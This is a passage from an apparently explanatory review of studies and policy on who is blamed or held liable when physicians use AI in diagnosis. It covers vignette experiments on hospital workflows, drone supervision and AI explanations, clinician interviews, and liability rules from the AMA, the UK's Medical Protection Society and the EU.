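The second experiment compared three ways a physician can work with an AI. The 602 participants, 356 of them in the UK and 182 in the United States, read about a hospital that had missed a patient's pneumonia on a chest image. In one version the AI worked alone, and in another the physician did.

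The other three versions described a collaboration. In the autonomous workflow, the AI does the main task and the physician has only limited oversight. In the sequential workflow, the AI goes first and the physician reviews its output, which in this story meant looking only at the areas the AI had flagged. In the interactive workflow, the physician examines the whole image and combines the AI's input with an independent assessment.

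| Workflow | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician only | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Giving a physician a limited oversight role did not measurably reduce blame on the hospital. In this sequential workflow, all three ratings were slightly but not significantly lower than with AI alone, and still significantly higher than with a physician alone. Only the interactive workflow had significantly lower ratings than AI alone, for responsibility (p < 0.001) and complaints (p = 0.002).

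The interactive workflow's rating for legal action was 0.53 points below that of AI alone (p = 0.068) and 0.37 points above that of a physician alone, but neither difference was significant. The data are compatible with the interactive workflow removing all of the AI's effect on legal action or none of it. Lower responsibility ratings are not enough to determine which, because responsibility and legal action had a correlation of only 0.48 in this experiment.

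Choi and colleagues write that reactions to the interactive workflow did not differ from reactions to a physician alone, meaning that any difference was not statistically significant. The responsibility ratings of 4.87 and 4.82 are nearly identical, but their confidence intervals imply that the true difference could be about 0.4 points, or roughly half of the gap between AI alone and a physician alone. Similarly, the experiment does not rule out that sequential review lowers the hospital's responsibility rating by as much as half a point.

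Choi and colleagues did not test the three collaborations against one another, a comparison that would help a hospital choose a workflow. A rough calculation from their reported confidence intervals suggests that ratings of the hospital's responsibility were about 0.5 points lower with the interactive workflow than with the sequential one, give or take 0.4. The difference for complaints was similar, give or take 0.5. For legal action it was only 0.25, which could easily be chance.

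### Why checking the flagged areas did not help

If the AI fails to flag the part of the lung that shows pneumonia, a physician who looks only at the flagged areas can dismiss false alarms but will miss the pneumonia. For this patient, the sequential workflow is no safer than the AI alone. A physician who examines the whole image could still find the pneumonia.

If people consider whether the hospital could have prevented the harm, as the Path Model of Blame proposes, then how much of the image it has physicians examine would matter. When a hospital has physicians check only the areas the AI flags, no physician checks the rest. If the physician examines the whole image and still misses the pneumonia, the hospital did provide a check that could have worked, and the error resembles one that physicians made before they had AI.

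This explanation fits the ratings, but Choi and colleagues did not test it. They told participants what the physician had done and measured three reactions to the hospital. They did not ask participants whether the error was preventable, whether the hospital had been careless, or whether the AI was suited to the task. The experiment therefore shows that the description of the workflow changed people's reactions, but it does not show which belief was responsible.

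Kim explained the blame differently to Cambridge Judge Business School, saying that people think AI cannot diagnose their particular situation, yet hospitals use it for many diagnoses. On this explanation, people fault the hospital for relying on a tool they consider unsuitable, and the interactive workflow helps because a human considers the individual patient. Discussing people who give chatbots too little information about their symptoms, Kim also says that researchers do not properly understand why people have such a bias.

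A third possible explanation is that participants who read about a physician examining the whole image blamed the physician. All three explanations predict roughly the ratings in the table. An experiment could distinguish the first from Kim's by varying where the pneumonia was. If people care whether the check could have worked, they should hold the hospital less responsible when a sequential physician overlooks a pneumonia inside a flagged area than when the pneumonia is outside one. Kim's explanation does not predict this difference.

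The Institute of Metabolic Science in Cambridge, which funded the research, summarises it more generously, saying that patients felt more comfortable with AI when physicians were clearly reviewing, interpreting and validating its recommendations. But the experiments did not measure comfort, and the physician in the sequential workflow also reviewed the AI's output.

### When an algorithm's error costs an organisation less

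Other surveys find that people hold hospitals responsible for unsupervised AI. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 110 of 146 respondents (75%) agreed that the hospital should be responsible for inaccurate results if it used AI without human supervision. In *How I would like AI used for my imaging*, an earlier survey of children and young people, 113 of 171 (66%) agreed. Without a comparison to an unsupervised human, these figures do not show that people hold hospitals more responsible when AI is used. The German ratings of Maria's case suggest that they do, since participants rated her hospital's management as more responsible when the adviser was an AI.

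Research on companies has found the opposite. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on how consumers respond when a brand causes harm. People generally thought less badly of the brand when an algorithm had made the error than when employees had. Srinivasan and Abi argue that people perceive less of a mind in an algorithm, hold it less responsible and therefore resent the brand less. If people judged hospitals the same way, AI alone should have produced the lowest ratings in Choi and colleagues' experiments, but it produced some of the highest.

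Some of the exceptions that Srinivasan and Abi found may explain the difference. In one experiment, the average attitude towards Twitter (higher is more favourable) was 4.76 after an error by an ordinary algorithm, 4.20 after a human error and 4.21 after an error by a machine learning algorithm. The advantage over human error therefore disappeared when the algorithm used machine learning, as medical AI that reads images normally does.

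The kind of task also affected how people judged the institution. In another experiment, a university had wrongly rejected Asian American applicants. When the error concerned test scores, participants were more lenient towards the university if an algorithm had made it (4.46, against 3.99 for employees). When the error concerned personality, such as likability, they were harsher if an algorithm had made it (3.76, against 4.28 for employees). People who think of diagnosis as a matter of judgment might likewise be harsher towards a hospital when its AI makes the error.

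Srinivasan and Abi also tested promises of more supervision after an error, and their result gives some reason to doubt that hospitals should advertise human oversight. They told 368 people that an error had led Fiat Chrysler to recall 4.8 million vehicles, and that the company would increase either human or technological supervision. When an algorithm had made the error, attitudes were worse after the promise of human supervision (4.13) than technological supervision (4.71). Srinivasan and Abi advise companies not to publicise human supervision in such cases.

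Every version of the experiment included a promise, so it does not show that promising human supervision is worse than saying nothing. The timing also differs, since Fiat Chrysler made its promise after the harm, whereas the physician in the interactive workflow had examined the image before anyone knew about the pneumonia. A hospital that announces after a missed diagnosis that physicians will now examine whole images may mainly draw attention to their not having done so before.

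### Whether the blame moves to the physician

Participants rated the hospital 0.72 points less responsible under the interactive workflow than under AI alone. They did not rate the physician, the AI or its developer, so the experiment cannot show whether they held someone else more responsible instead. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a protocol for an experiment on AI in facial surgery, notes that in surveys the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care. The experiment may therefore have left out the person people blame most.

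*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) gives reason to worry that using AI could increase the blame placed on physicians. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a harmful mistake made by a team, where it was unclear which member was responsible. They assigned more responsibility to a human who had worked with an AI than to one who had worked with another human. The paper proposes that people see an AI as constrained, so the human seems to have acted more freely.

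If that also holds in hospitals, a physician who visibly takes charge of the diagnosis could draw blame away from the hospital. Whether this would be unfair depends on how much control the physician has. A physician with enough time to examine every image properly can reasonably answer for a missed pneumonia. But if the physician has only a few seconds for each image, while the hospital tells the public that its physicians assess images independently, the physician would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for an error they had little power to prevent.

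But a thorough reading might protect the physician as well. In the double-read experiment that Penn State describes, mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Having participants rate both the hospital and the physician after the same story would help to settle this.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a study in which people held both the developers and the users of a machine responsible for harm, but expected developers to pay more. Someone who considers the hospital highly responsible may still think the AI company should pay.

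### Whether a thorough-looking workflow catches more errors

Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative clinical process rather than a standalone decision-maker. This advice is too broad, because two of the three collaborative workflows made no significant difference compared with AI alone. The useful message would be that a physician examines the whole image, and the hospital would have to make sure that this is true.

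Even then, patients might be no safer. The hospital missed the pneumonia in all five versions of the story, so the ratings don't measure how often each workflow would miss pneumonia. Other experiments suggest that physicians can look at the whole image and still miss what the AI left unmarked.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve X-rays had a lesion that no box marked and no misleading boxes elsewhere. One radiologist found eight of these lesions without the boxes and only two with them. The other two improved slightly with the boxes, from seven to eight and from five to seven. All three could look at the entire lungs with or without the boxes.

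This is only a hint, because there were just three radiologists and twelve such images, and all three read the images with the boxes first. But the first radiologist's result is what one would expect from someone who takes the absence of a box as a sign that nothing is there.

The share of an image that a radiologist looks at is also a poor guide to accuracy. When a box correctly marked the lesion, the radiologists looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs than they did without boxes, and they found more lesions. Matsumoto and colleagues also describe a mammography study in which readers with AI support looked at less of the breast but were more accurate.

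Greater scepticism towards an AI does not always lead to more accurate decisions. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared an AI with a human as the first of two readers. When the first reader was wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

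Hospitals could also ask physicians to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's, which might make their judgement more independent. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with a language model, tested both orders on written diagnostic cases. Clinicians scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those using conventional resources when the AI gave the first opinion, and 6.8 points higher when it gave the second. The difference between the two orders was not significant, so the trial does not show that either order is better.

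A hospital that uses AI to handle more scans may also struggle to keep its physicians' examinations independent of the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, with no change in patient mortality. When the AI found no embolism, the radiologists agreed 97% of the time. The agreement rate alone cannot show whether they examined those scans fully or barely looked.

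A hospital cannot learn whether its physicians catch what the AI misses by counting how often they overrule it. After radiologists in one hospital system had diagnosed embolisms that the AI had not found, both the radiologists and the AI found no embolism in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, though treatment could also have dissolved the clots. A hospital would instead need to have other experts reread a sample of the scans that the AI had cleared, without seeing the AI's or the physicians' findings.

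## Whether people who check an AI still feel responsible

A hospital that has physicians examine whole images relies on them to do it carefully, even when they are busy and the AI is usually right. One argument for human oversight is that people who feel responsible for the result will be careful. But working with an AI may weaken that feeling, especially if the system limits what they can do.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who check an automated system still feel responsible, using 274 participants who supervised a simulated delivery drone. The participants were members of the public, presumably with little experience of drones, and no patient or real drone could be harmed. But their role resembled that of a clinician overseeing an AI, because the system did the work and they had to step in when it had problems.

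### Supervising a drone with fewer options

Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a drone flying by itself. After 30 seconds, an alarm signalled a problem such as strong wind or a low battery. When the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, such as landing or flying higher. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one of them.

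In the first nine situations, the available actions always included the one that would save the drone, so participants with a single option only had to accept it. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they, the system and its developer were responsible for the crash.

Participants with one option felt less responsible than those in the other three groups, whose ratings did not differ significantly from one another. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change significantly with the number of options. According to the paper's abstract, neither did ratings of the AI's responsibility, but the paper's results include a small but significant difference in those ratings between the groups with one and six options. By a rough calculation from the reported test statistics, the number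 of options accounted for about 36% of the variation in how responsible participants felt and about 4% of the variation in how responsible they held the AI.

Having only one option changed participants' sense of their own responsibility much more than their view of anyone else's, so they did not simply shift responsibility to the machine. This is consistent with the idea that responsibility is not a fixed amount divided among those involved. A clinician who can only approve an AI's output might likewise feel less responsible for a mistake without holding the hospital or the developer more responsible.

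Faas and colleagues infer that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, partly because they held it about as responsible as its developer. The questionnaire doesn't establish this, because someone who agrees that "the system was responsible for the crash" may only mean that it caused the crash. "The system" could also mean the software flying the drone or the software greying out the options.

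### Choices that could not save the drone

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against "pseudo-choices", which give the overseer something to select but no way to prevent harm.

But the crash that participants judged was itself a case of pseudo-choice, since none of their options would have saved the drone. Participants with two or six options still felt more responsible than those with one and saw a stronger causal link between their own actions and the crash, so their sense of responsibility followed the choice they appeared to have rather than their actual control.

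The earlier rounds may have contributed to this. Participants with several options had chosen wrongly more often, so they had reason to think the last crash was another of their mistakes. Participants with one option had seen that accepting it worked every time before the crash.

A radiologist who can overrule an AI but has only a few seconds for each scan might likewise feel fully responsible for missing a tumour they had no time to find, and might agree with anyone who put all the blame on them.

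Removing all choice also has drawbacks. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in the same experiment who had only one option felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and that both effects grew over the ten rounds. The paper also cites a case study of loan officers whose main task was to enter data into an AI and pass on its decisions. They began manipulating the data to regain some influence over the outcome.

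Removing only some of the options did not improve decisions. Participants with one option were the most accurate in the first nine rounds, but those with two were no more accurate than those with six. The researchers had kept the wrong actions that people chose most often in an earlier study, so the group with two options still faced the most tempting mistake. A diagnostic system that narrows a list to two similar diseases may likewise leave the physician with the hardest part of the decision.

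### Blame after a poisonous mushroom

An AI can also explain its advice and leave the user free to choose any option. The explanation might help the user notice a mistake. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Mara and colleagues, 2024) studied how such explanations affect blame in two experiments with 911 participants in total. In the first, 410 people looked at photographs of 15 mushrooms and decided which to pick, with help from an AI app called Forestly. About half saw only the app's classification. The others also saw example images and the regions of the photograph that had most influenced the classification.

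All participants then imagined that they had picked a mushroom on the AI's recommendation and given it to a friend, who was poisoned. They rated from 1 to 7 how much blame they and the AI each deserved. Participants who had seen explanations blamed the AI less (3.72, against 4.15 without explanations), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. They blamed themselves slightly more (5.53 against 5.34), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

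Leichtmann and colleagues suggest that an explanation gives users a chance to notice the error, which makes it harder to use the AI as an excuse. If so, self-blame should also have risen, but there is no clear sign that it did. The story also omitted the app's explanation for the poisonous mushroom, so participants could not know whether the explanation would have revealed the mistake.

The second experiment, with 501 people and ten mushrooms, did not reproduce the effect. It compared no explanation with three kinds of explanation, each shown to a separate group. Average blame for the AI was 4.72 without an explanation and between 4.53 and 4.62 with one, and none of the differences was significant. But all three differences were in the same direction as in the first experiment, and the confidence intervals were wide enough to include an effect as large as the first one. Explanations may therefore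 lower blame for the AI a little or not at all.

This time the researchers also asked participants whether they could have recognised that the classification was wrong. Those who thought so blamed themselves more, as the Path Model of Blame predicts, but the correlation was only 0.17, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in self-blame. Self-blame was more closely related to how severe participants considered the poisoning (0.25). Feeling guilty could also have led participants to either belief.

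Participants showed little sign of using the AI as a scapegoat. Those who blamed it more blamed themselves neither more nor less (a correlation of 0.01), but they tended to blame its developers more (0.63). On average, participants rated the AI's blame above the midpoint (4.63 out of 7) but its responsibility for its own actions below the midpoint (2.36 out of 5). Some may have blamed "the AI" when they meant its developers.

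### Explanations in an emergency room

*Blaming Humans and Machines* tested explanations in three studies, two of them about a medical decision, with 1,153 people in total. In the first medical study, 406 participants read about Taylor, a woman who goes to an emergency room after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, common symptoms of a heart attack. The hospital's AI classifies her as non-critical. Depending on the version, it gives no reason, gives her lack of pre-existing conditions as the reason, or gives her being a woman as the reason. After eight hours, she either sees a doctor and gets medication or has a heart attack and dies.

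Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the hospital deserved. Compared with no explanation, the explanation about pre-existing conditions did not significantly change the blame given to any of them. Taylor's death increased blame for all three, most of all for the hospital.

The other medical study, with 538 participants, added cases of kidney failure and discrimination by race. A third study, with 209 participants, was about a job application. A combined analysis of all three again found that a simple explanation did not change blame. A discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer and, to a lesser degree, for the organisation using the AI. It did not increase blame for the AI, even though participants considered the decision unfair.

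Participants' comments on their ratings help to explain this. The researchers analysed comments from 993 participants, of whom 417 pointed to the machine's role in the decision or said that it was to blame, and 174 rejected the idea of blaming a machine. Details of the story alone accounted for about 3% of the variation in blame for the AI. Adding these two categories of comment and two similar ones raised that to about 44%.

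The researchers conclude that how much people blame an AI depends mainly on whether they think blaming a machine makes sense. But participants wrote their comments to justify their ratings, so the two were bound to agree. Someone who has just given the AI no blame is likely to write that software cannot be at fault. Still, if many people have decided whether a machine can be blamed before they read the story, no explanation from the AI will change their answer much.

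### Why explanations mattered in only one experiment

Ordinary explanations may make little difference to how much people blame the AI. They clearly lowered blame for it only in the first mushroom experiment, and that effect was small and did not appear in the second. Changes in the story and questionnaire seem to have mattered more. Among people who saw no explanations, self-blame fell from 5.34 in the first mushroom experiment to 4.61 in the second, while blame for the AI rose from 4.15 to 4.72. The second story described the friend as very interested in mushrooms, and its questionnaire added the friend and the developers as people to blame.

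If the first effect is real, the most plausible reason is that the explanations made users better able to prevent errors. Forestly's users saw the explanations while deciding and could notice, for instance, that the app had relied on the grass around a mushroom. Taylor's explanation came with a decision the AI had already made, and nobody in the story had the task of checking it, so the explanation could not help anyone prevent an error.

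The participants also had different roles. In the mushroom experiments, they had used the app themselves and were judging their own part in a friend's poisoning, while those who read about Taylor were judging a hospital from outside. A physician who follows a wrong recommendation is in a position like that of the app users, while a juror or a relative of the patient judges from outside. The physician could therefore disagree with the juror or relative about how much an explanation should have helped.

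An explanation could also make users seem better able to catch an error than they are. The community health workers in Uttar Pradesh mistook an app's explanations of its diagnoses for pictures of symptoms. A supervisor who knew only that the app explained its diagnoses might blame them for missing a mistake.

### What clinicians report about their own responsibility

Most evidence on how responsible clinicians feel comes from interviews. In *Exploring doctors’ perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer*, most doctors agreed that responsibility for care stays with them and their team. But a concern also came up in the interviews that future doctors may feel less responsible for decisions made with AI. Some general practice trainees in Germany said something similar in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. These are predictions, and the doctors could be wrong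 about how they or their successors will feel.

Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, gave each of 68 clinicians in Germany one of three stories about an AI. In intensive care, the AI recommends a treatment that departs from guidelines. In an emergency room, clinicians and the AI disagree under time pressure. In cancer care, a physician and a patient discuss the AI's individual recommendation. The clinicians' ratings of responsibility did not differ significantly between the stories, but their ratings of explainability did.

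With only about 23 clinicians per story, the study could have missed a moderate difference in responsibility. Every story included an AI, so the ratings cannot show whether clinicians feel less responsible with one than without. The study did not measure how carefully the clinicians would have checked the AI's advice.

A strong sense of responsibility may also lead physicians to avoid using an AI. For *It's still 100% on me*, researchers asked 19 American physicians to imagine using a tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians felt responsible for their patients, and to their colleagues, hospital and profession. But they were unsure of their legal liability, so they would not have used the tool's recommendations.

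### Whether feeling responsible improves checking

None of these studies shows that clinicians who feel more responsible check an AI more carefully, though the link is plausible. The closest test is a randomised experiment that varied what physicians were told about their responsibility but did not measure how responsible they felt.

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu had 96 licensed physicians diagnose ten written cases each. The physicians gave a diagnosis, saw advice from a language model (GPT-5.2), and could revise their answer if the two differed. One group received no statement about responsibility. A second was told that physicians bore full responsibility, and a third that physicians shared it equally with the AI's side. The fourth group had "dynamic" responsibility, so its physicians were reminded of their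 accountability when they and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility statement | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible produced about one more correct diagnosis in 240. The group told that responsibility was equal was less accurate than the group given no statement, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.07). Its members' confidence matched their accuracy significantly less well. Only the dynamic reminders clearly improved accuracy.

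The reminders may have worked by directing physicians' attention to the cases that most needed a second look, rather than by making them feel responsible at the right moment. Physicians in the dynamic group were less inclined to credit the diagnoses entirely to themselves than those in the full-responsibility group, and they found the task less demanding. Credit is not the same as responsibility, but these answers do not suggest that physicians in the dynamic group felt fully responsible.

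The dynamic group also revised its diagnoses more often than the groups with full responsibility or no statement. If the AI was usually right, following it more often could have improved accuracy without careful checking. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the equal-responsibility group revised about as often and did worst. Each group had only 24 physicians, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. A reminder that depends on the physician and the AI disagreeing also cannot help when both make the same mistake.

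The results of the drone experiment are no clearer. Participants with one option felt the least responsible. They also made the most accurate decisions, because for nine rounds the AI had left them only the right action. Among participants with more options, Faas and colleagues found that those who felt more autonomous decided more accurately. Feeling in control may have made them more careful, but they may equally have felt in control because they saved more drones.

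Other studies measure how people check an AI, or the results of their checking, but not whether they feel responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so they did much better when the suggestion was wrong but still rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly.

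*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics, found from software logs that senior clinicians checked the AI's output more actively than junior ones. Senior clinicians usually carry more responsibility, but they also know better what to look for, so the difference doesn't show that they felt more responsible. The copilot also made clinicians significantly more confident without making them significantly more accurate, so checking an AI's output can reassure people without correcting their mistakes.

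Refusing to follow an AI's advice is not evidence of careful checking, because a doctor who never looked at the advice would also resist all of its mistakes. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were right kept their judgment against wrong advice in 85.6% of cases, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its advice in only 10% of cases.

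To test this directly, researchers would have to vary how responsible clinicians feel, confirm that the feeling changed, and record what the clinicians examine before accepting or rejecting advice that is sometimes wrong. They would need to ask at least some participants about responsibility after the task, because answering the question beforehand may make clinicians check more carefully than usual.

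## How professional bodies and the law allocate responsibility

A physician can feel fully responsible for a patient without knowing who would have to pay if an AI's advice harmed that patient. In March 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' organisation in the United States, reported from its annual survey on AI that 81% of physicians used AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023 (AMA, 2026). Physicians ranked clear liability frameworks highest among the regulatory actions that might increase their trust in AI.

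A World Health Organization survey released in November 2025 found that only four countries in the organization's European region had standards on who is liable when an AI makes an error, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*.

Maria's physician missed her tumour after looking at the image and following an AI that had found none. The German public has already judged this case, which makes it useful for comparing the rules that professional bodies and legislators have proposed or passed.

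### The American Medical Association's framework

On 29 October 2026, the AMA published a framework for liability when clinical AI harms patients. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. According to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026), the framework builds on the AMA's recent guidance for organisations that use clinical AI.

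The AMA released a governance framework on 13 October for AI agents that perform clinical functions such as triage or diagnosis. Under the framework, Kallur writes in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, health care providers should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm. The framework is voluntary, but KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that the framework's questions will guide the AMA's work on liability.

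The rule resembles the conditions of knowledge and control that philosophers set for moral responsibility. Philosophers usually treat these conditions as a minimum, so it is possible that nobody meets them. A hospital can instead use the AMA's list to compare the participants and place responsibility with whoever had the most control, even if nobody had much.

In Maria's case, each party knew something different. The developer knew which images it had used for training and how often the system missed tumours in tests. The hospital knew whether it had tried the system on its own patients and how much time it gave physicians for each image. The physician saw Maria's image. Becker's Hospital Review describes a proposal, the Pillay Framework, that divides duties in a similar way. Developers are responsible for data quality, performance claims and known limitations, and health systems for local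 testing, workflow and training. Clinicians are responsible for using the AI appropriately, checking its output in proportion to the risk, and documenting when they rely on it or override it.

A contract can undo such a division. In an indemnification clause, one side promises to cover the other's losses, so a clause that protects the vendor can leave a hospital or medical practice paying for a fault in the software. Bruce reports that the AMA's framework targets vendor indemnification clauses. Licence terms can have a similar effect. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

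NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises buyers to negotiate for indemnification, adequate insurance on the developer's side, and an agreement that the disclaimers in the terms of service do not apply. But a physician whose hospital has already signed the contract has no chance to negotiate.

KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece by a former independent medical examiner in Texas, argues that a disclaimer can make things worse for clinicians because they have agreed in writing that the judgment was theirs alone. The writer argues that real review requires a framework, the records, enough time to compare them, and the authority to decide. A clinician who receives a finished recommendation to sign has a reviewer's liability without these conditions, which is the legal counterpart of a moral crumple zone.

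### A shield for following the AI and for rejecting it

On 9 November, the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, adopted more specific demands. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

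The AMA also wants legal protection for physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who reject its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. This protection would work against mock jurors' tendency to punish radiologists who overruled a correct AI.

Some errors clearly fit the principle that responsibility follows knowledge and control. Legal and medical experts cited by Bettelheim warn that an AI could misjudge how urgent a case is without the attending doctor knowing. The AMA notes that an AI could recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that the physician may be unable to check. The principle is harder to apply to Maria's physician, because the image was available to examine.

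Taken literally, the two protections would cover physicians whether they follow incorrect advice from the AI or reject correct advice. Neither choice would be legally safer, so physicians could do what seems best for the patient. But they would also lose much of the legal reason to read the scan carefully. And when a physician rejects correct advice, the vendor has done nothing wrong, so the patient might have nobody to sue. A narrower law would avoid this by keeping physicians liable for misreading the scan, while providing that rejecting the AI's advice is not in itself evidence of negligence.

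The protection also depends on what "as intended" means. If the developer instructs physicians to examine every image independently, a physician who only glanced at Maria's has not used the AI as intended and loses the protection. That seems fair if the physician had time to look. But the developer writes the instructions and could demand more checking than any busy physician can do, which would have the same effect as the disclaimer.

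Each group in this debate wants someone else to bear more of the burden. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in a "black box". AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, is urging the US regulator not to impose monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. The AMA also has an interest, because its policy would protect the physicians it represents.

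### The British "liability sink"

The Medical Protection Society (MPS), which supports doctors facing claims, published the report *Closing the AI Liability Gap* in June 2026. In an accompanying statement, *"Widening gulf" between AI and the law* (Medical Protection, 2026), the MPS warned that clinicians may bear all the legal responsibility for harm to a patient even if the AI was defective.

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product is liable for injuries the product causes, even if the producer was not careless. But the act does not clearly count AI systems as products, so an injured patient may find it easier to bring a negligence claim against the National Health Service or a private doctor. The Medical Protection Society wants legislation that classifies AI systems as products.

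Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* quotes the MPS on two legal risks for clinicians who use AI. Those who reject an appropriate output may be accused of negligence, while those who follow an inappropriate one may become a "liability sink", the obvious target for a damages claim despite having little control over the system. Unlike a moral crumple zone, which takes the blame, a liability sink takes the legal claims, so a doctor can be one even if everyone, including the patient, thinks the software was at fault.

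Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners (GPs), reports an MPS example in which a GP follows an AI's recommendation to increase a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The patient has a haemorrhage, goes to hospital and later brings a claim against the GP. The MPS accepts that the GP remains responsible for prescribing, but argues that the developer should also be liable for the flawed advice. It is therefore asking for less than the AMA, which wants to protect a physician who used the tool as intended.

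The warning that clinicians could absorb all the responsibility may be too strong. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's commentary, considers a clinician who reasonably used an AI that turned out to be wrong. The defence will argue that the clinician was not negligent, and if the court agrees, the claim against the clinician fails. The patient must then claim against the developer or supplier, but it is unclear whether software counts as a product.

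The same gap in the law can hurt either side. The physician's side pays for the AI's mistake if Maria's physician settles to avoid a trial, but Maria bears the loss if the physician defends the claim and wins. The MPS statement emphasises the danger to physicians but also acknowledges that patients struggle to bring product liability claims.

The government has not committed to the MPS's recommendations. According to AI Brief (2026), a news digest, the Department of Health and Social Care said it would review them, and NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS, was drafting guidance. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the 1987 act. Osborne Clarke's *UK product liability* (2026) reports that the review covers whether the act deals adequately with the risks of AI and digital products, and that software developers could face claims as a result.

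### Reasons to keep the clinician answerable

One argument for holding the clinician liable is that nobody else can stop a particular error. A developer can reduce the number of tumours its system misses, but only someone who looks at Maria's image can notice that it missed hers. The Pillay Framework therefore keeps a human clinician as the final decision-maker. If the law protected physicians whenever they followed the AI, following it would be the easiest way to avoid a lawsuit, which would encourage automation bias.

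Patients also have a practical reason to want the doctor held liable. One of the surgical patients in Germany wanted the surgeon alone to be liable, so that patients would not have to pursue the manufacturer. A patient knows the doctor's name and can ask what happened, but may not know that the hospital used an AI.

These arguments justify liability for failing to check, but not for an error that proper checking would have missed. Negligence law already makes this distinction in theory, because liability depends on whether the physician took reasonable care. Bevan Brittan's *AI in healthcare*, another law firm's commentary, traces English case law on clinical negligence to a 1957 decision, *Bolam*. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did. The test is hard to apply to AI because doctors have not yet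 agreed on how much they should check it.

A law could give patients the single defendant they want without making the doctor bear the final cost. It could let a patient claim compensation from the hospital and let the hospital recover the money from the developer, so that the developer still pays for its own faults.

Bevan Brittan also suggests asking what happens if hospitals leave things as they are, as well as what happens if AI goes wrong. Too much liability could keep a useful system out of clinics. This is a reason for caution about the physician's liability, and also about the developer's, because developers will pass on the cost of claims or avoid risky uses.

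### European rules on oversight and defective products

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight, and a separate law covers compensation for defective products. The Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI that reads medical images. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and decide to disregard or override it.

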